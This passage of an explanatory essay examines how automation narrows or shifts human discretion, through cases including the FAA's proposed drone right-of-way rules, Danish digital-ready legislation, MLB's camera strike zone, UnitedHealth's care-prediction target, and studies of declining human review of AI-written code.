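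These limits make detection expensive and unreliable but still possible. GAO found that the FAA had approved cameras, microphones and radar for at least one operator each. One company's drones automatically steer away from any aircraft they detect by ADS-B or sound.

### A glider over farmland

The FAA restated its right-of-way proposal in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice asking for further comments. A drone operating under Part 108 would have priority over a crewed aircraft unless one of four exceptions applied:

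- The crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative device.
- It is in Class B or Class C airspace, which surrounds busy airports.
- It is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.
- It is over a Category 5 area, the FAA's highest class of population density.

The drones would mostly stay below 400 feet. Some could weigh up to 1,320 pounds with their load, according to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*.

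Suppose a glider without a transmitter is 300 feet above farmland when a drone approaches from ahead. The glider's pilot has probably run out of rising air and picked a field to land in. At 50 knots, with a glide ratio of 30 to 1, the glider will land in less than two minutes. It must still yield to the drone because no exception applies. The glider isn't broadcasting, the farmland lies outside Class B and C airspace and isn't densely populated, and the field isn't an airport.

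The drone might have no means of detecting the glider, because the proposal would require drones to detect silent aircraft only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas. The pilot would therefore have to see the drone. If the drone is flying at 60 miles an hour, the two are closing at about 52 metres per second, and a pilot who notices it 300 metres away has less than six seconds to avoid it, close to the ground and without an engine.

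A pilot may well not notice a drone at all. A 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study, quoted by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2025), modelled how well pilots could spot small drones near airports. It found that the probability was far below 50% in every case, and well under 10% for drones like those that hobbyists fly. Part 108 would require drones to carry lights, and the largest would be much easier to see, so these figures are probably too low for some of them.

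If the same glider is broadcasting, the drone must yield. A drone that picks up the signal three miles away has about a minute and a half to change course, and the pilot can concentrate on landing. The table applies the proposal to variations on this encounter.

| Glider's situation | Does the drone have to yield? |
|---|---|
| Silent, over farmland | No |
| Broadcasting, over farmland | Yes |
| Transmitter has failed without the pilot noticing | No |
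| Silent, landing at an airport | Yes |
| Broadcasting, within 50 feet of a power line | No |

The last row reflects a further provision on "shielded areas", which include the space within 50 feet of power lines, railway tracks, bridges and pipelines. According to the National Agricultural Aviation Association (NAAA), which represents crop-dusting pilots, drones there would not have to yield to crewed aircraft, even those broadcasting their position. The FAA considers crop dusters very unlikely to fly in such places. Pilots' groups reply that crewed aircraft regularly fly that close to infrastructure.

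A failed transmitter is the most dangerous case, because the pilot expects the drone to give way and the drone's operator expects the air to be empty. The mine control system in Western Australia also treated a missing signal as a sign that nothing was there. The FAA has asked whether the devices should warn users when they stop working. The Air Line Pilots Association says they should, but Ambrose reports in *Rulemaking Watch* that the association is concerned such devices could give pilots a false sense of security and make them look out less carefully.

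Some drones might not receive the signal even from a working device. As proposed, the portable alternatives to ADS-B would transmit directly to nearby aircraft and not to the FAA's ground stations. AOPA points out that the proposal doesn't explicitly require drones to carry a receiver, and that some drones might rely on data relayed from those ground stations. The glider would then have legal priority over a drone that couldn't receive its signal. Requiring receivers on drones would fix this fairly easily.

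### Who should carry the equipment?

According to the FAA, the public sent in about 3,100 comments, and more than half discussed the right of way. That reflects how much the issue matters to people who fly, but it doesn't settle who is right, since pilots' groups had urged their members to write.

AOPA, which has 300,000 members, objects most strongly to making priority depend on equipment instead of manoeuvrability. A drone that can stop and hover would have priority over a glider that can do neither, if the glider lacked the required equipment. At least 17,000 crewed aircraft in the United States have no electrical system and so cannot carry ADS-B Out. AOPA also thinks drones should not have priority over aircraft with people in them, except in a few cases, such as when a highly visible drone is hovering to inspect something.

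The figure of 17,000 is less decisive than it appears, because the FAA says the portable device it has in mind would work in any crewed aircraft without an electrical system. AOPA itself wants such devices, and says glider, balloon and ultralight pilots have been asking for them for years. But the FAA proposed to make the right of way depend on a device that pilots could not yet buy. The Experimental Aircraft Association, which represents people who build and fly light aircraft, complained that nobody was making or selling it (EAA, 2025). The FAA already had a standard for a simple beacon, but no manufacturer had produced one, partly because of the development cost.

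AOPA's other main argument is that drone operators, as the new entrants, should bear the cost. Pilots of crewed aircraft were there first, have bought a great deal of compulsory equipment over the decades, and pay fees and taxes that support the federal aviation trust fund, to which drone operators have not had to contribute. Being there first is a weak argument on its own, since by that reasoning no newcomer could ever ask anyone to change. It is stronger when the newcomer also creates the danger and makes money from it, as drone companies would.

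Drone operators reply that the sensors are too expensive and add too little safety. Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, told the FAA that requiring drones to detect silent aircraft would not bring enough safety benefit in every use to justify the added weight and complexity, Ambrose reports. Other operators argued that giving equipped drones priority would reduce the need for expensive onboard sensors. Operators also want to fly many more drones than case-by-case waivers allow. The FAA expected the commercial drone fleet to grow from about 1 million at the end of 2025 to 1.18 million by 2029, though only some of those drones would fly out of sight. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Badgi (2026) sees large potential benefits in emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics.

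The industry does not agree on this. Amazon, whose delivery drones already detect and avoid obstacles, considers such equipment essential for every Part 108 drone, partly because drones must also avoid birds and kites. A requirement would cost Amazon less than rivals without the equipment, but Amazon's position still makes it harder to argue that sensors are impractical. Sensors do not prevent every collision, however. In October 2025, two Amazon drones, each weighing more than 50 pounds, hit the same crane in Arizona within minutes of each other.

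The drone operators' best argument is that drones far outnumber aircraft without beacons. Suppose a portable beacon costs $500 and a set of drone sensors costs $2,000. Equipping all 17,000 aircraft without electrical systems would cost $8.5 million, while equipping 100,000 drones would cost $200 million. Even if five times as many aircraft needed beacons, the total would be $42.5 million. These prices are only illustrative, but beacons would have to be very expensive, or drones very few, for equipping the drones to cost less.

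That is a good reason to have beacons, but it doesn't follow that pilots should pay for them. Drone companies could buy every beacon in the example and still save more than $150 million. AOPA asked for a subsidy like the rebate that the FAA offered before ADS-B Out became compulsory in much American airspace in 2020. With a subsidy, pilots would still have to charge the device, mount it properly and accept being tracked. Pilots' groups told GAO that some pilots already avoid ADS-B because they fear the authorities could use it to enforce noise rules.

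Beacons also can't fully replace sensors. Batteries run down, and in the FAA's tests of portable devices, the signal weakened depending on where the device sat in the cockpit, which way it faced and how the aircraft was built. Some military and police aircraft fly sensitive missions with their transmitters off. Officials at the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to detect and avoid other aircraft. The FAA's proposal would nevertheless let drones rely on such broadcasts across most of the country.

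The proposed rule would do little to prevent collisions between drones and aircraft that don't broadcast their position, because it requires pilots to yield to drones they probably can't see. In those cases, it would mostly change who is to blame. The rule would make people safer mainly by persuading pilots to buy beacons, and a rebate could achieve much of that without taking away anyone's right of way.

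The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out for all crewed flights below 500 feet but rejected the idea because of the cost and burden. Many commenters wanted a requirement of this kind. Ambrose reports that the Commercial Drone Alliance, a trade group, proposed requiring all crewed aircraft below 500 feet to carry a transmitter and drones to always yield to those that do. The FAA's version is less strict because pilots who don't transmit may still fly, but they give up their right of way.

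The proposal would also be hard to follow from the cockpit. Population categories don't match boundaries that a pilot can see, so the right of way could change in mid-flight without the pilot knowing. AOPA asks why the number of people on the ground should decide who yields in the air. EAA notes that the proposal barely addresses ultralights, which American law classes as vehicles that must already keep clear of all aircraft, including drones. It is therefore unclear whether a beacon would give an ultralight pilot any priority.

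### Drone pilots can see, but pilots can't

Pilots who bought a transmitter would still not see the drones on their displays. The FAA generally prohibits small drones from broadcasting by ADS-B because so many of them could overload the frequencies that crewed aircraft and ground stations depend on. The law firm DLA Piper (2025), summarising the comments, reports objections to a "one-way visibility gap".

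Drones broadcast an identification signal called Remote ID over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, but the FAA designed it to help police find a drone's operator. A researcher told GAO that the signal's range varies greatly, and that some beacons that meet the FAA's standard reach only a fraction of the distance a pilot would need. The FAA plans for every aircraft, crewed or not, to eventually share its location electronically, with the first parts of the system working by about 2035.

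GAO found that the FAA had not said who would do what to meet that goal, what it would cost or which technical milestones had to come first. A timeline for drones' ability to detect and avoid aircraft ran to 2030 but listed no milestones after 2026. FAA officials said that they had few resources and had concentrated on the new rule and on waivers. The Department of Transportation accepted GAO's recommendation to fill these gaps. GAO's report shows that the FAA asked pilots to make themselves visible before it had worked out how to make drones visible to pilots. GAO did not say whether drones should have priority.

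### Europe, Britain and Australia

The European Union requires crewed aircraft to be electronically visible only in certain airspace. Under U-space, its system for managing drone traffic, each country can designate airspace where drones use shared digital services. Since January 2023, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/666, which amended Europe's rules of the air, has required crewed aircraft in such airspace to make themselves continuously "electronically conspicuous" unless air traffic controllers are handling them. Pilots can do so with ADS-B, with a low-power radio device, or over a mobile phone network.

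In return, the companies that run U-space services pass the aircraft's position to drone operators, who must act to avoid a collision. Where air traffic controllers are in charge, they can close part of the U-space area to drones while a crewed aircraft passes through.

In a European U-space area, the glider pilot would break the rules by landing in a field without carrying a beacon, though the drone's operator would still have a duty to avoid the glider if possible. Outside U-space, the pilot would need no beacon and would keep the usual priority. The FAA's proposal would not require anyone to carry a transmitter, but its penalty for not transmitting would apply almost everywhere below 400 feet. Europe's approach is easier to limit because a government has to designate each area and can be asked to justify it. However, the requirement could still spread as governments designate more areas.

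The EU adopted its U-space rules after Britain had left, so they don't apply there. British operators flying drones out of sight have often relied on temporary danger areas, blocks of airspace that other pilots in practice avoid while the drone is flying. Pilots don't have to buy anything, but they lose access to the airspace, much as workers lose access to part of a factory floor when a robot is fenced off. That is tolerable for a short trial but much less so for a permanent network of delivery routes. From 2020 the British government refunded half the price of a conspicuity device, up to £250.

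Australia also offers a rebate until 2027 to encourage pilots to fit ADS-B voluntarily, according to AVweb's *Australia ADS-B Plan Comes as U.S. Weighs Part 108 Right-of-Way*. Australian officials have said the equipment will become increasingly necessary as drones and air taxis arrive. Governments can therefore subsidise the equipment before deciding whether to penalise pilots who don't fit it.

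### The unfinished rule

The idea of tying priority to equipment came from a committee that the FAA set up in 2021. In its 2022 report, the committee recommended that crewed aircraft without a transmitter yield to drones. AOPA, which took part, says that all the industry members leading the committee came from the drone business and that the pilots' representatives formally disagreed with the report. The FAA told GAO that the recommendation did not account for the limitations of low-flying aircraft without ADS-B, or of police and military aircraft that had switched it off. The FAA's 2025 proposal added exceptions and the portable device but kept the basic idea.

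Pilots could object before the rule took effect. After the first comment period closed in October 2025, the FAA held two listening sessions with drone manufacturers and industry associations on January 6, 2026. On January 28 it reopened comments for 14 days, but only on electronic conspicuity and right of way.

The notice was somewhat unfair to critics who wanted drones to bear more of the cost. The FAA wrote that they had not offered solutions to the practical problems other commenters raised. AOPA's letter had proposed several, including sensors on drones in all airspace and subsidised beacons for pilots, though it said little about how operators would overcome the sensors' weight and cost.

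The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 gave the agency 16 months from publishing its proposal to issue a final rule, setting a deadline of December 7, 2026. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews major federal rules, had been examining the final version since July 10 and was still doing so on December 3, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The FAA had not published the rule by then, so its final terms on right of way were still unknown.

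Ambrose expects the final rule to reaffirm the priority of crewed aircraft in at least some low-altitude airspace and to include some electronic conspicuity requirement for drones. This prediction comes from the second round of comments, and the FAA could still keep its original plan. If it does, the date the change takes effect will matter a great deal, because in January 2026 the agency was still asking the public whether a suitable portable device existed, who made it and how soon American pilots could buy one.

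## Do computers narrow the judgement that officials and professionals may use?

A drone that relies on radio signals can't avoid a glider that isn't sending one, so the FAA proposed getting pilots to transmit. Similarly, a benefits computer can't allow for a hardship that nobody has entered in a database, and the usual solution in offices is to reduce discretion. Either legislators rewrite a rule so that it depends only on facts a computer can read, or an employer lets staff go on judging cases but makes it harder for them to disagree with the computer.

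### Laws that a computer can apply

In January 2018 every party in the Danish parliament backed the government's *Agreement on digital-ready legislation*, which required new laws to be "digital by default" from July 1. The parties complained that exceptions and vague concepts confused citizens, slowed decisions and made public IT projects late and expensive. *Danish Digital Design and the Gradual Erosion of Technology Neutral Administrative Law* (Gøtze, 2024) cites an estimate of 1.5 billion kroner, about 200 million euros, for cleaning up after one failed system for collecting tax debts.

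The agreement set seven principles for drafting laws. Most concern matters such as plain wording, data security, shared public infrastructure and fraud prevention. The principle that affects discretion most is that a law should allow officials to automate all or part of the work of deciding cases, which requires objective criteria. In an example from the Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Guidance on digital-ready legislation* (2018), an official has to interpret "majority of the year", but anyone can check "more than 250 calendar days per year" by counting.

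The two phrases don't mean the same thing. Half a year is about 183 days, so a person who has lived in Denmark for 200 days meets the vague test but fails the precise one. A drafter could have written "more than 183 days", which a computer could apply just as easily. The example is only an illustration, but it shows how a change that looks technical can alter who qualifies for a benefit.

The agreement still allows discretionary clauses. It reserves objective rules for matters that need no professional judgement, and it names child welfare and support for marginalised people as areas where specialists should keep using theirs. In other areas, ministries must ask whether they can minimise discretion. The agency suggests that they study past decisions, turn the common patterns into fixed criteria, and keep discretion for a "residual group" of people who don't fit them.

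A ministry that departs from the principles has to explain why in the notes to its bill. Gøtze, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, objects that Parliament doesn't have to explain a choice to replace judgement with a fixed rule, so the fixed rule looks like the only option.

Nobody seems to have counted how many discretionary clauses have disappeared. The nearest measure is in the Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Evaluation of the effort to make legislation digital-ready* (2021), which covers bills that ministries sent to the agency for comment. The share that met the automation principle rose from 9% of 118 bills in the 2018–19 session to 31% of 100 bills in the next. The agency considered the principle relevant to about half of the bills in each session, and compliance among those rose from roughly a fifth to three-fifths. Some of these bills may never have needed any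 discretion, so the figures are better evidence of drafting habits than of lost judgement. Older laws changed much less, and 63% of the senior officials interviewed said their ministry had made no systematic check of its existing laws.

One of the evaluation's success stories closely matches the worry about adapting people to machines. Danish cities restrict polluting vans and lorries, and cameras now check number plates against the vehicle register. Because a camera can identify a vehicle but not its driver, the law makes the owner liable for the fine unless the driver accepts responsibility. This lets the authorities issue nearly all fines automatically. Owners now have to establish with their drivers who was at the wheel, which the police would otherwise have had to do.

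*From discretion to algorithms* (Justesen and Plesner, 2018), based on interviews with managers across the Danish public sector, describes a similar reversal. Office software was supposed to take over routine work, but there was not enough of it, so organisations had to create more by removing the parts of the law that called for professional judgement. This comes close to Winner's reverse adaptation, though the managers also had ordinary reasons for wanting simpler rules.

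### A pension for Arne

Fixed criteria don't always make a law simple. Before Denmark's 2019 election, the Social Democrats promised early retirement to people who had started work young. Their campaign featured Arne Juhl, a 59-year-old brewery worker, and the scheme became known as the Arne pension. The party wanted everyone who met objective criteria to have a right to the pension, so that nobody would have to persuade an official that they were worn out.

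*Digitaliseringsklar lovgivning i Danmark* (Røhl, Plesner and Motzfeldt, 2025) describes a Danish early-retirement law whose basic rule was short. In 2022, a 61-year-old who had spent 42, 43 or 44 years in the labour market could retire one, two or three years early. But legislators had to define a year in the labour market for apprentices, the self-employed, people on parental leave and people who had worked abroad. For employees, the law mostly counts contributions to a supplementary pension fund, using a formula that varies with the decade and the worker's age. A further set of regulations added 64 sections.

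Full automation failed too. Far more applicants than expected needed evidence that wasn't in the registers, often from the National Archives, where staff generally had to search by hand. Parliament passed another law in November 2021 to give requests for this evidence priority and paid the archives 12.1 million kroner to handle them. Some applicants found it hard to work out what they were entitled to or how to prove it.

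Officials also still had to judge evidence. An old tax record might show a person's income for a year but not whether it came from wages or benefits, and an official had to decide whether the other documents filled that gap. The national appeals board examined five refusals and corrected the agency's reading of the rules in all five.

Røhl and colleagues conclude that a rule can't be both simple and objective when it covers complicated lives. The Arne pension is a hard case because it depends on records from the 1970s and Parliament passed the law in a hurry. A scheme based on last year's income would be much easier to automate. Still, discretion shifted from judging whether a person deserved to retire to judging whether an old payslip was sufficient proof.

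### From judging cases to maintaining a system

Bovens and Zouridis (2002) described a similar movement of discretion in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. Large public agencies used to employ many officials who met clients and had ample room to judge each case. In some areas those officials had disappeared, and the key people were now systems analysts and software designers. In one of their Dutch examples, traffic fines, a camera catches a speeding car, a computer finds the owner and posts the fine, and the remaining staff mostly maintain the system, answer questions and handle objections.

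The analysts may never see a case, but they make choices that an official used to make. For instance, the pension agency had to decide how to round an applicant's working hours, and the appeals board later told it to round them differently. A rounding mistake in a program harms every applicant in the same position, rather than just the one an official was dealing with, but a single correction to the program can fix all later cases.

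Errors in a program matter less if people can complain about them. The Danish agency's guidance gives an appeal heard by a human being as an example of a suitable safeguard for automated decisions. Gøtze discusses the government's computer-generated property valuations, which affect the tax bills of about 2.3 million owners. The law let owners complain about the final valuation but not the preliminary one, although they could be taxed on it. When the agency published the preliminary valuations in September 2023, a great many were plainly wrong. Gøtze's criticism is stronger here than on discretion in general, because the owners lost the right to complain just when they needed it.

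Danish politicians have since moved some way towards the critics' position. In a text published by the parliament, Folketinget, several parties agreed to look at whether the policy should focus more on how a bill affects citizens and businesses.

### Baseball's strike zone

Baseball is a small example where the old and new rules are easy to compare. When a batter doesn't swing, a pitch that passes through the strike zone is a strike and any other pitch is a ball. From 1996 the top of the zone was midway between the batter's shoulders and the top of his uniform trousers as he stood ready to swing, according to FanGraphs' *The Strike Zone Is Shrinking. Here's How*. The bottom was just below the kneecap. The umpire had to judge this for each batter while watching a ball that often travels at more than 90 miles an hour.

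In 2026 Major League Baseball let players appeal to cameras and wrote a new definition of the strike zone for the cameras to use. The zone is now a flat rectangle over the middle of home plate, 17 inches wide, with its top at 53.5% of the batter's height and its bottom at 27%. For a batter who is six feet tall, it runs from 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground, whether he stands upright or crouches. Newsday reports that the league measures players without shoes between 10 a.m. and noon, because people get shorter during the day.

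Flattening the strike zone changed which pitches are strikes. The old zone had depth, so a pitch that clipped any part of it was a strike. Now only the ball's position at the middle of the plate matters, 8.5 inches behind the front edge. A curveball falling at 10 degrees drops about 1.5 inches by then. If the top of the ball is an inch above the bottom of the zone at the front of the plate, it is half an inch below it at the middle. That pitch used to be a strike and is now a ball. The league also tested a three-dimensional zone, according to CBS Sports' *How does MLB's ball-strike challenge system work?*.

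Umpires had followed neither definition exactly. They tended to call an oval zone, which leaves out the corners of the rectangle. The players' union asked the league for data because players wanted to know the new zone's size, especially where its top was. In MLBPA's *Complete ABS challenge K-Zone Data*, the union told them that for many but not all hitters, the zone would be lower at the top and higher at the bottom than the one umpires had been calling. CBS Sports suggests that batters who crouch may be at a slight disadvantage because the league measures them standing straight. Pitchers got a smaller target on many pitches, and Fox News reported that walks, which a batter earns by taking four balls, had risen sharply.

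The cameras may not have needed a new rule. According to Baseball Savant (2026), the league's statistics site, its zones depended on the batter's stance until 2025, so the league already had a way to estimate them. A fixed zone also lets batters and pitchers know in advance where it is, and nobody can shrink it by crouching. Measurement was a strong reason for the change, but fairness and simplicity probably counted too.

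Umpires still call every pitch first. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) counted 4,452 challenges by about mid-June, of which 53.3% overturned the umpire's call. Players challenge only the calls they doubt, so umpires' error rate across all pitches is lower. But the scoreboard shows each overturned call to the whole stadium, which gives umpires a good reason to stop calling an oval strike zone.

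### When disagreeing with the machine is costly

An employer can put much more pressure on staff who disagree with a computer than a scoreboard can. The American insurer UnitedHealth has used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. The patients were in Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide the public health coverage for older Americans. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which said that internal documents set staff a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected.

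One per cent is a very narrow margin, less than five hours on a predicted stay of 20 days. The target may have applied to an average across many patients, which would leave a little more room. A case manager with 25 such patients would have 500 predicted days and an allowance of five. One patient who needed an extra working week would use it up, and any further extension would require another patient to leave earlier than predicted.

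A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes the program's developer, told Becker's that the program is a guide to help providers and families plan care, and that coverage decisions follow federal criteria and the patient's plan (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). That may be accurate, but staff will treat a guide as a rule if managers judge them by how closely they follow it, whatever the official policy.

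The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in 2023. They allege that it used the program to deny care that its insurance agreements promised, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents in six of the seven categories the families had requested, at least in part, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for expert evidence and for deciding whether the families can sue on behalf of other patients. By August, the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence about insurance premiums (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). The court had not yet ruled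 on whether the program had overridden doctors, so the 1% target remains a reported allegation.

Chinese courts put a different kind of pressure on judges. The Supreme People's Court wants judges to decide similar cases alike. Some courts have software that compares a judge's draft with earlier judgments in similar cases and sends an alert if the outcome differs too much. The alert can also go to the judge's superiors. Guidance the Supreme People's Court issued in December 2022 encourages such alerts, but it also lets judges decline help from AI and forbids AI to decide cases in their place. Earlier that year, the *South China Morning Post* had reported that judges who rejected the machine's recommendation had to explain why in writing.

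It is reasonable to ask a judge for a written explanation, and appeal courts ask for much the same. The concern is who reads it and what happens to the judge. China holds judges responsible for their cases for life, so a cautious judge may prefer to avoid the risk of an unusual judgment with an official alert attached.

The rule for triggering an alert also affects how far sentences narrow. Suppose sentences for a certain kind of theft run from 6 to 14 months, with an average of 10. If the software flags any sentence more than 20% from the average, judges who want to avoid alerts will stay between 8 and 12 months, and the narrowing stops there. If it instead flags the most unusual tenth of sentences, some will always be flagged, so the range shrinks each time judges move towards the middle. A sentence that was ordinary a few years ago then sets off an alert. The software would be comparing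 judges with a consensus it had helped to produce.

### What consistency is worth

Some official discretion isn't worth keeping. In August 2020 the Danish parliament decided to give 1,000 kroner to everyone who had received certain public benefits that April. A pension body drew up a list from public registers and paid about 2.2 million people without asking them to apply. People the registers missed could claim the money afterwards. Having officials judge each case would have delayed the payments with no clear benefit.

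Discretion also lets officials treat people unfairly, as reformers argued about jaywalking enforcement. Patients have a similar complaint when their rehabilitation depends on which case manager is assigned to them. The Danish parties argued that simple rules would make citizens more certain of their rights and give specialists more time for difficult cases, and both are real benefits.

But a consistent system can also repeat the same mistake. If a program underestimates how long people who live alone need to recover, it will do so for all of them. Its errors are easier to find than a biased official's if outside auditors get access, because they can run thousands of test cases through it. The families suing UnitedHealth needed a court order to get documents.

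### When staff override the machine

Staff don't always defer to a computer's score. A 2020 study looked at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate and a program gives them a risk score from 1 to 20. For the highest scores, workers needed a supervisor's approval to screen out a report. For a time, a technical fault made the program display some wrong scores, and the workers didn't know.

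Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later worked out what the scores should have been. They found that workers were less likely to follow the program when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers had other information, including what the caller had told them, which evidently led them to discount many of the wrong scores. This is good evidence that a modest hurdle doesn't stop competent people from using their judgement. But it comes from one county and an older kind of program, which gave a score with no argument for it.

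A chatbot can give plausible reasons for its advice, which makes the advice harder to dismiss. In a trial published in 2025 by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on using language models critically. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the others, though nobody had required them to follow the advice.

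Part of that gap is less alarming than it looks, because the comparison group had sound advice on all six cases. The doctors given planted errors were misled, but they also lost useful help. The trial doesn't show how they would have done with no advice. It still suggests that people can make mistakes by following a machine's advice even when there is no penalty for disagreeing.

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found almost the opposite. Researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge saw a computer's assessment of whether an arrested person was likely to miss court or commit another offence. The first analysis found that the assessment made little difference to the judge's decisions. A further analysis, published in 2025 by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, found that it didn't make the judge's bail decisions more accurate. Advice that officials can freely ignore may neither restrict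 them nor help them much.

The three studies differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast to any one cause. The call workers had fresh information of their own and the judge had long experience of such cases, while the doctors had a few written pages and an articulate adviser. None of the studies tested anything like a 1% target, which can give workers a reason to follow the machine even when they are sure it is wrong. The UnitedHealth documents could be more informative on that point than another experiment, if they record how often staff departed from the prediction and how managers responded.

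## Will capable AI agents need people to be more predictable, or less?

If a restriction exists because machines understand too little, better machines should remove the reason for it. A benefits computer that can't read a letter about someone's hardship works best under a law with no hardship clause, but an AI agent of late 2026 can read the letter, look up the file, compare the case with earlier ones and draft a decision. Jaywalking laws, however, came from the speed and number of cars. AI agents are also very fast and increasingly numerous, so they may lead to similar restrictions.

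### Coping with people as they are

In 2014 Autor saw learning from examples as the alternative to environmental control, and used chairs to illustrate it. If a programmer defines a chair as having legs, arms, a seat and a back, the definition excludes armless chairs, while a looser one includes tables. Learning software instead infers what chairs have in common from a large collection of labelled pictures, so the chairs don't have to be standardised. The method was still unreliable, and Google's car ran on its "invisible tracks". Autor reported that some computer scientists expected learning machines to be right on average but to miss many of the most important exceptions.

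Machines now handle far more exceptions than those sceptics expected. Waymo's cars have a better safety record than human drivers on streets where people jaywalk, and agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI whose coding agent, Codex, can reproduce a fault from a bug report, record a video of it and write a fix. It then runs the program to check the fix, responds to comments from colleagues and adds the change to the product. Codex uses the same tools as the engineers and regularly works on one task for more than six hours.

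In the Danish early-retirement law, legislators defined a year of work by a formula so that a computer could count it, but officials still had to judge old tax records. An AI agent can read a scanned tax record, compare it with a payslip and explain its conclusion. It will get some cases wrong, as officials did, but a ministry could now automate such decisions without removing every phrase that calls for interpretation. The ministry might still prefer fixed criteria because they apply equally to everyone and let people know whether they qualify.

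Agents also reduce the duty to adapt to computers in many small ways that people notice every day. For decades people have learned menus, typed dates in the required format and picked the closest match from a list. Now they can describe a problem in their own words and let the agent find the right form.

### More reliable agents, more failures

More reliable agents can still fail more often in total if people use them more. Suppose an agent meets 1,000 surprises a day and fails on one of them. If engineers make it ten times more reliable and people use it a hundred times as much, it meets 100,000 surprises a day and fails on ten, so newspapers have ten times as many failures to report.

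Suppose each failure costs the operator $1,000, and a rule restricting the people who deal with the agent would halve the number of surprises.

| | At first | Ten times more reliable, used a hundred times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises a day | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Failures a day | 1 | 10 |
| Operator's daily saving from the rule | $500 | $5,000 |
| Saving for each surprise prevented | $1 | $0.10 |

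Whether the rule is worth having depends on who pays for it and how. Some costs, such as maintaining a standard form, stay much the same however many people use the agent. If maintaining the form costs $2,000 a day, it is worth paying for only in the second case. Similarly, railway companies laid track once enough people were heading west.

Other costs grow with use, because each person has to do something extra. If preventing a surprise takes 25 cents' worth of somebody's time, the rule is worth having in the first case and wasteful in the second. But the operator doesn't pay for that time, and its own savings have grown tenfold. So more reliable agents can weaken the case for a restriction while giving companies more reason to want it.

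Faster agents add to the pressure on people to be predictable. Suppose a programmer takes four hours to write a change and a colleague takes half an hour to check it. The check takes 11% of the total time, but 75% if an agent writes the change in ten minutes. Doubling the agent's speed would then save five minutes, while dropping the check would save thirty. Anyone who departs from the usual procedure causes a similar delay if the agent has to wait while somebody sorts out the exception.

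Agents may also make people harder to predict. Developers mostly train and test AI systems on past behaviour, but *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) points out that people, institutions and other programs respond once a system is in use. The harder a system exploits a pattern, the faster others change the behaviour that produced it. In the paper's invented example, competing booking agents reserve tables that nobody will use, restaurants respond by overbooking, and diners find empty tables in restaurants that are officially full.

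A restaurant in that position might well ask everyone for a deposit, including people who book by telephone. Customers who had never used an agent would then have to adapt to a problem that agents created. The example is fictional, but Trivedi and colleagues also point out that financial regulators have repeatedly changed their rules in response to trading programs.

### Who still checks the code

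Programming is a good test of these arguments because programmers adopted agents early and their tools record who checked what. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year.

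The company reached the target in the tenth month, when AI was producing about 90% of pull requests. Total volume had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. People commented on about 39% of pull requests before the change and 21% after.

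People reviewed a smaller share of pull requests by the end, but a larger number. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number people reviewed more than doubled, from 89 to about 211, while the number with no human review rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

This happened without the company forbidding human review, though late in the period it began to approve some changes automatically. Pull requests written by AI took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging, which fits the prediction that the person checking becomes the slow step. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by letting work bypass its reviewers rather than by making them faster.

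The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, so there was no sudden collapse in quality. That measure would not detect slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair. The company was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on spending, so most firms have probably changed less.

Public code shows a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and this share hardly changed. The typical rate for AI pull requests was about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very prolific accounts may have caused it. The rate for "fleet operators", apparently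 people who run many agents at once, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. They were therefore already getting less review than most before agents were common.

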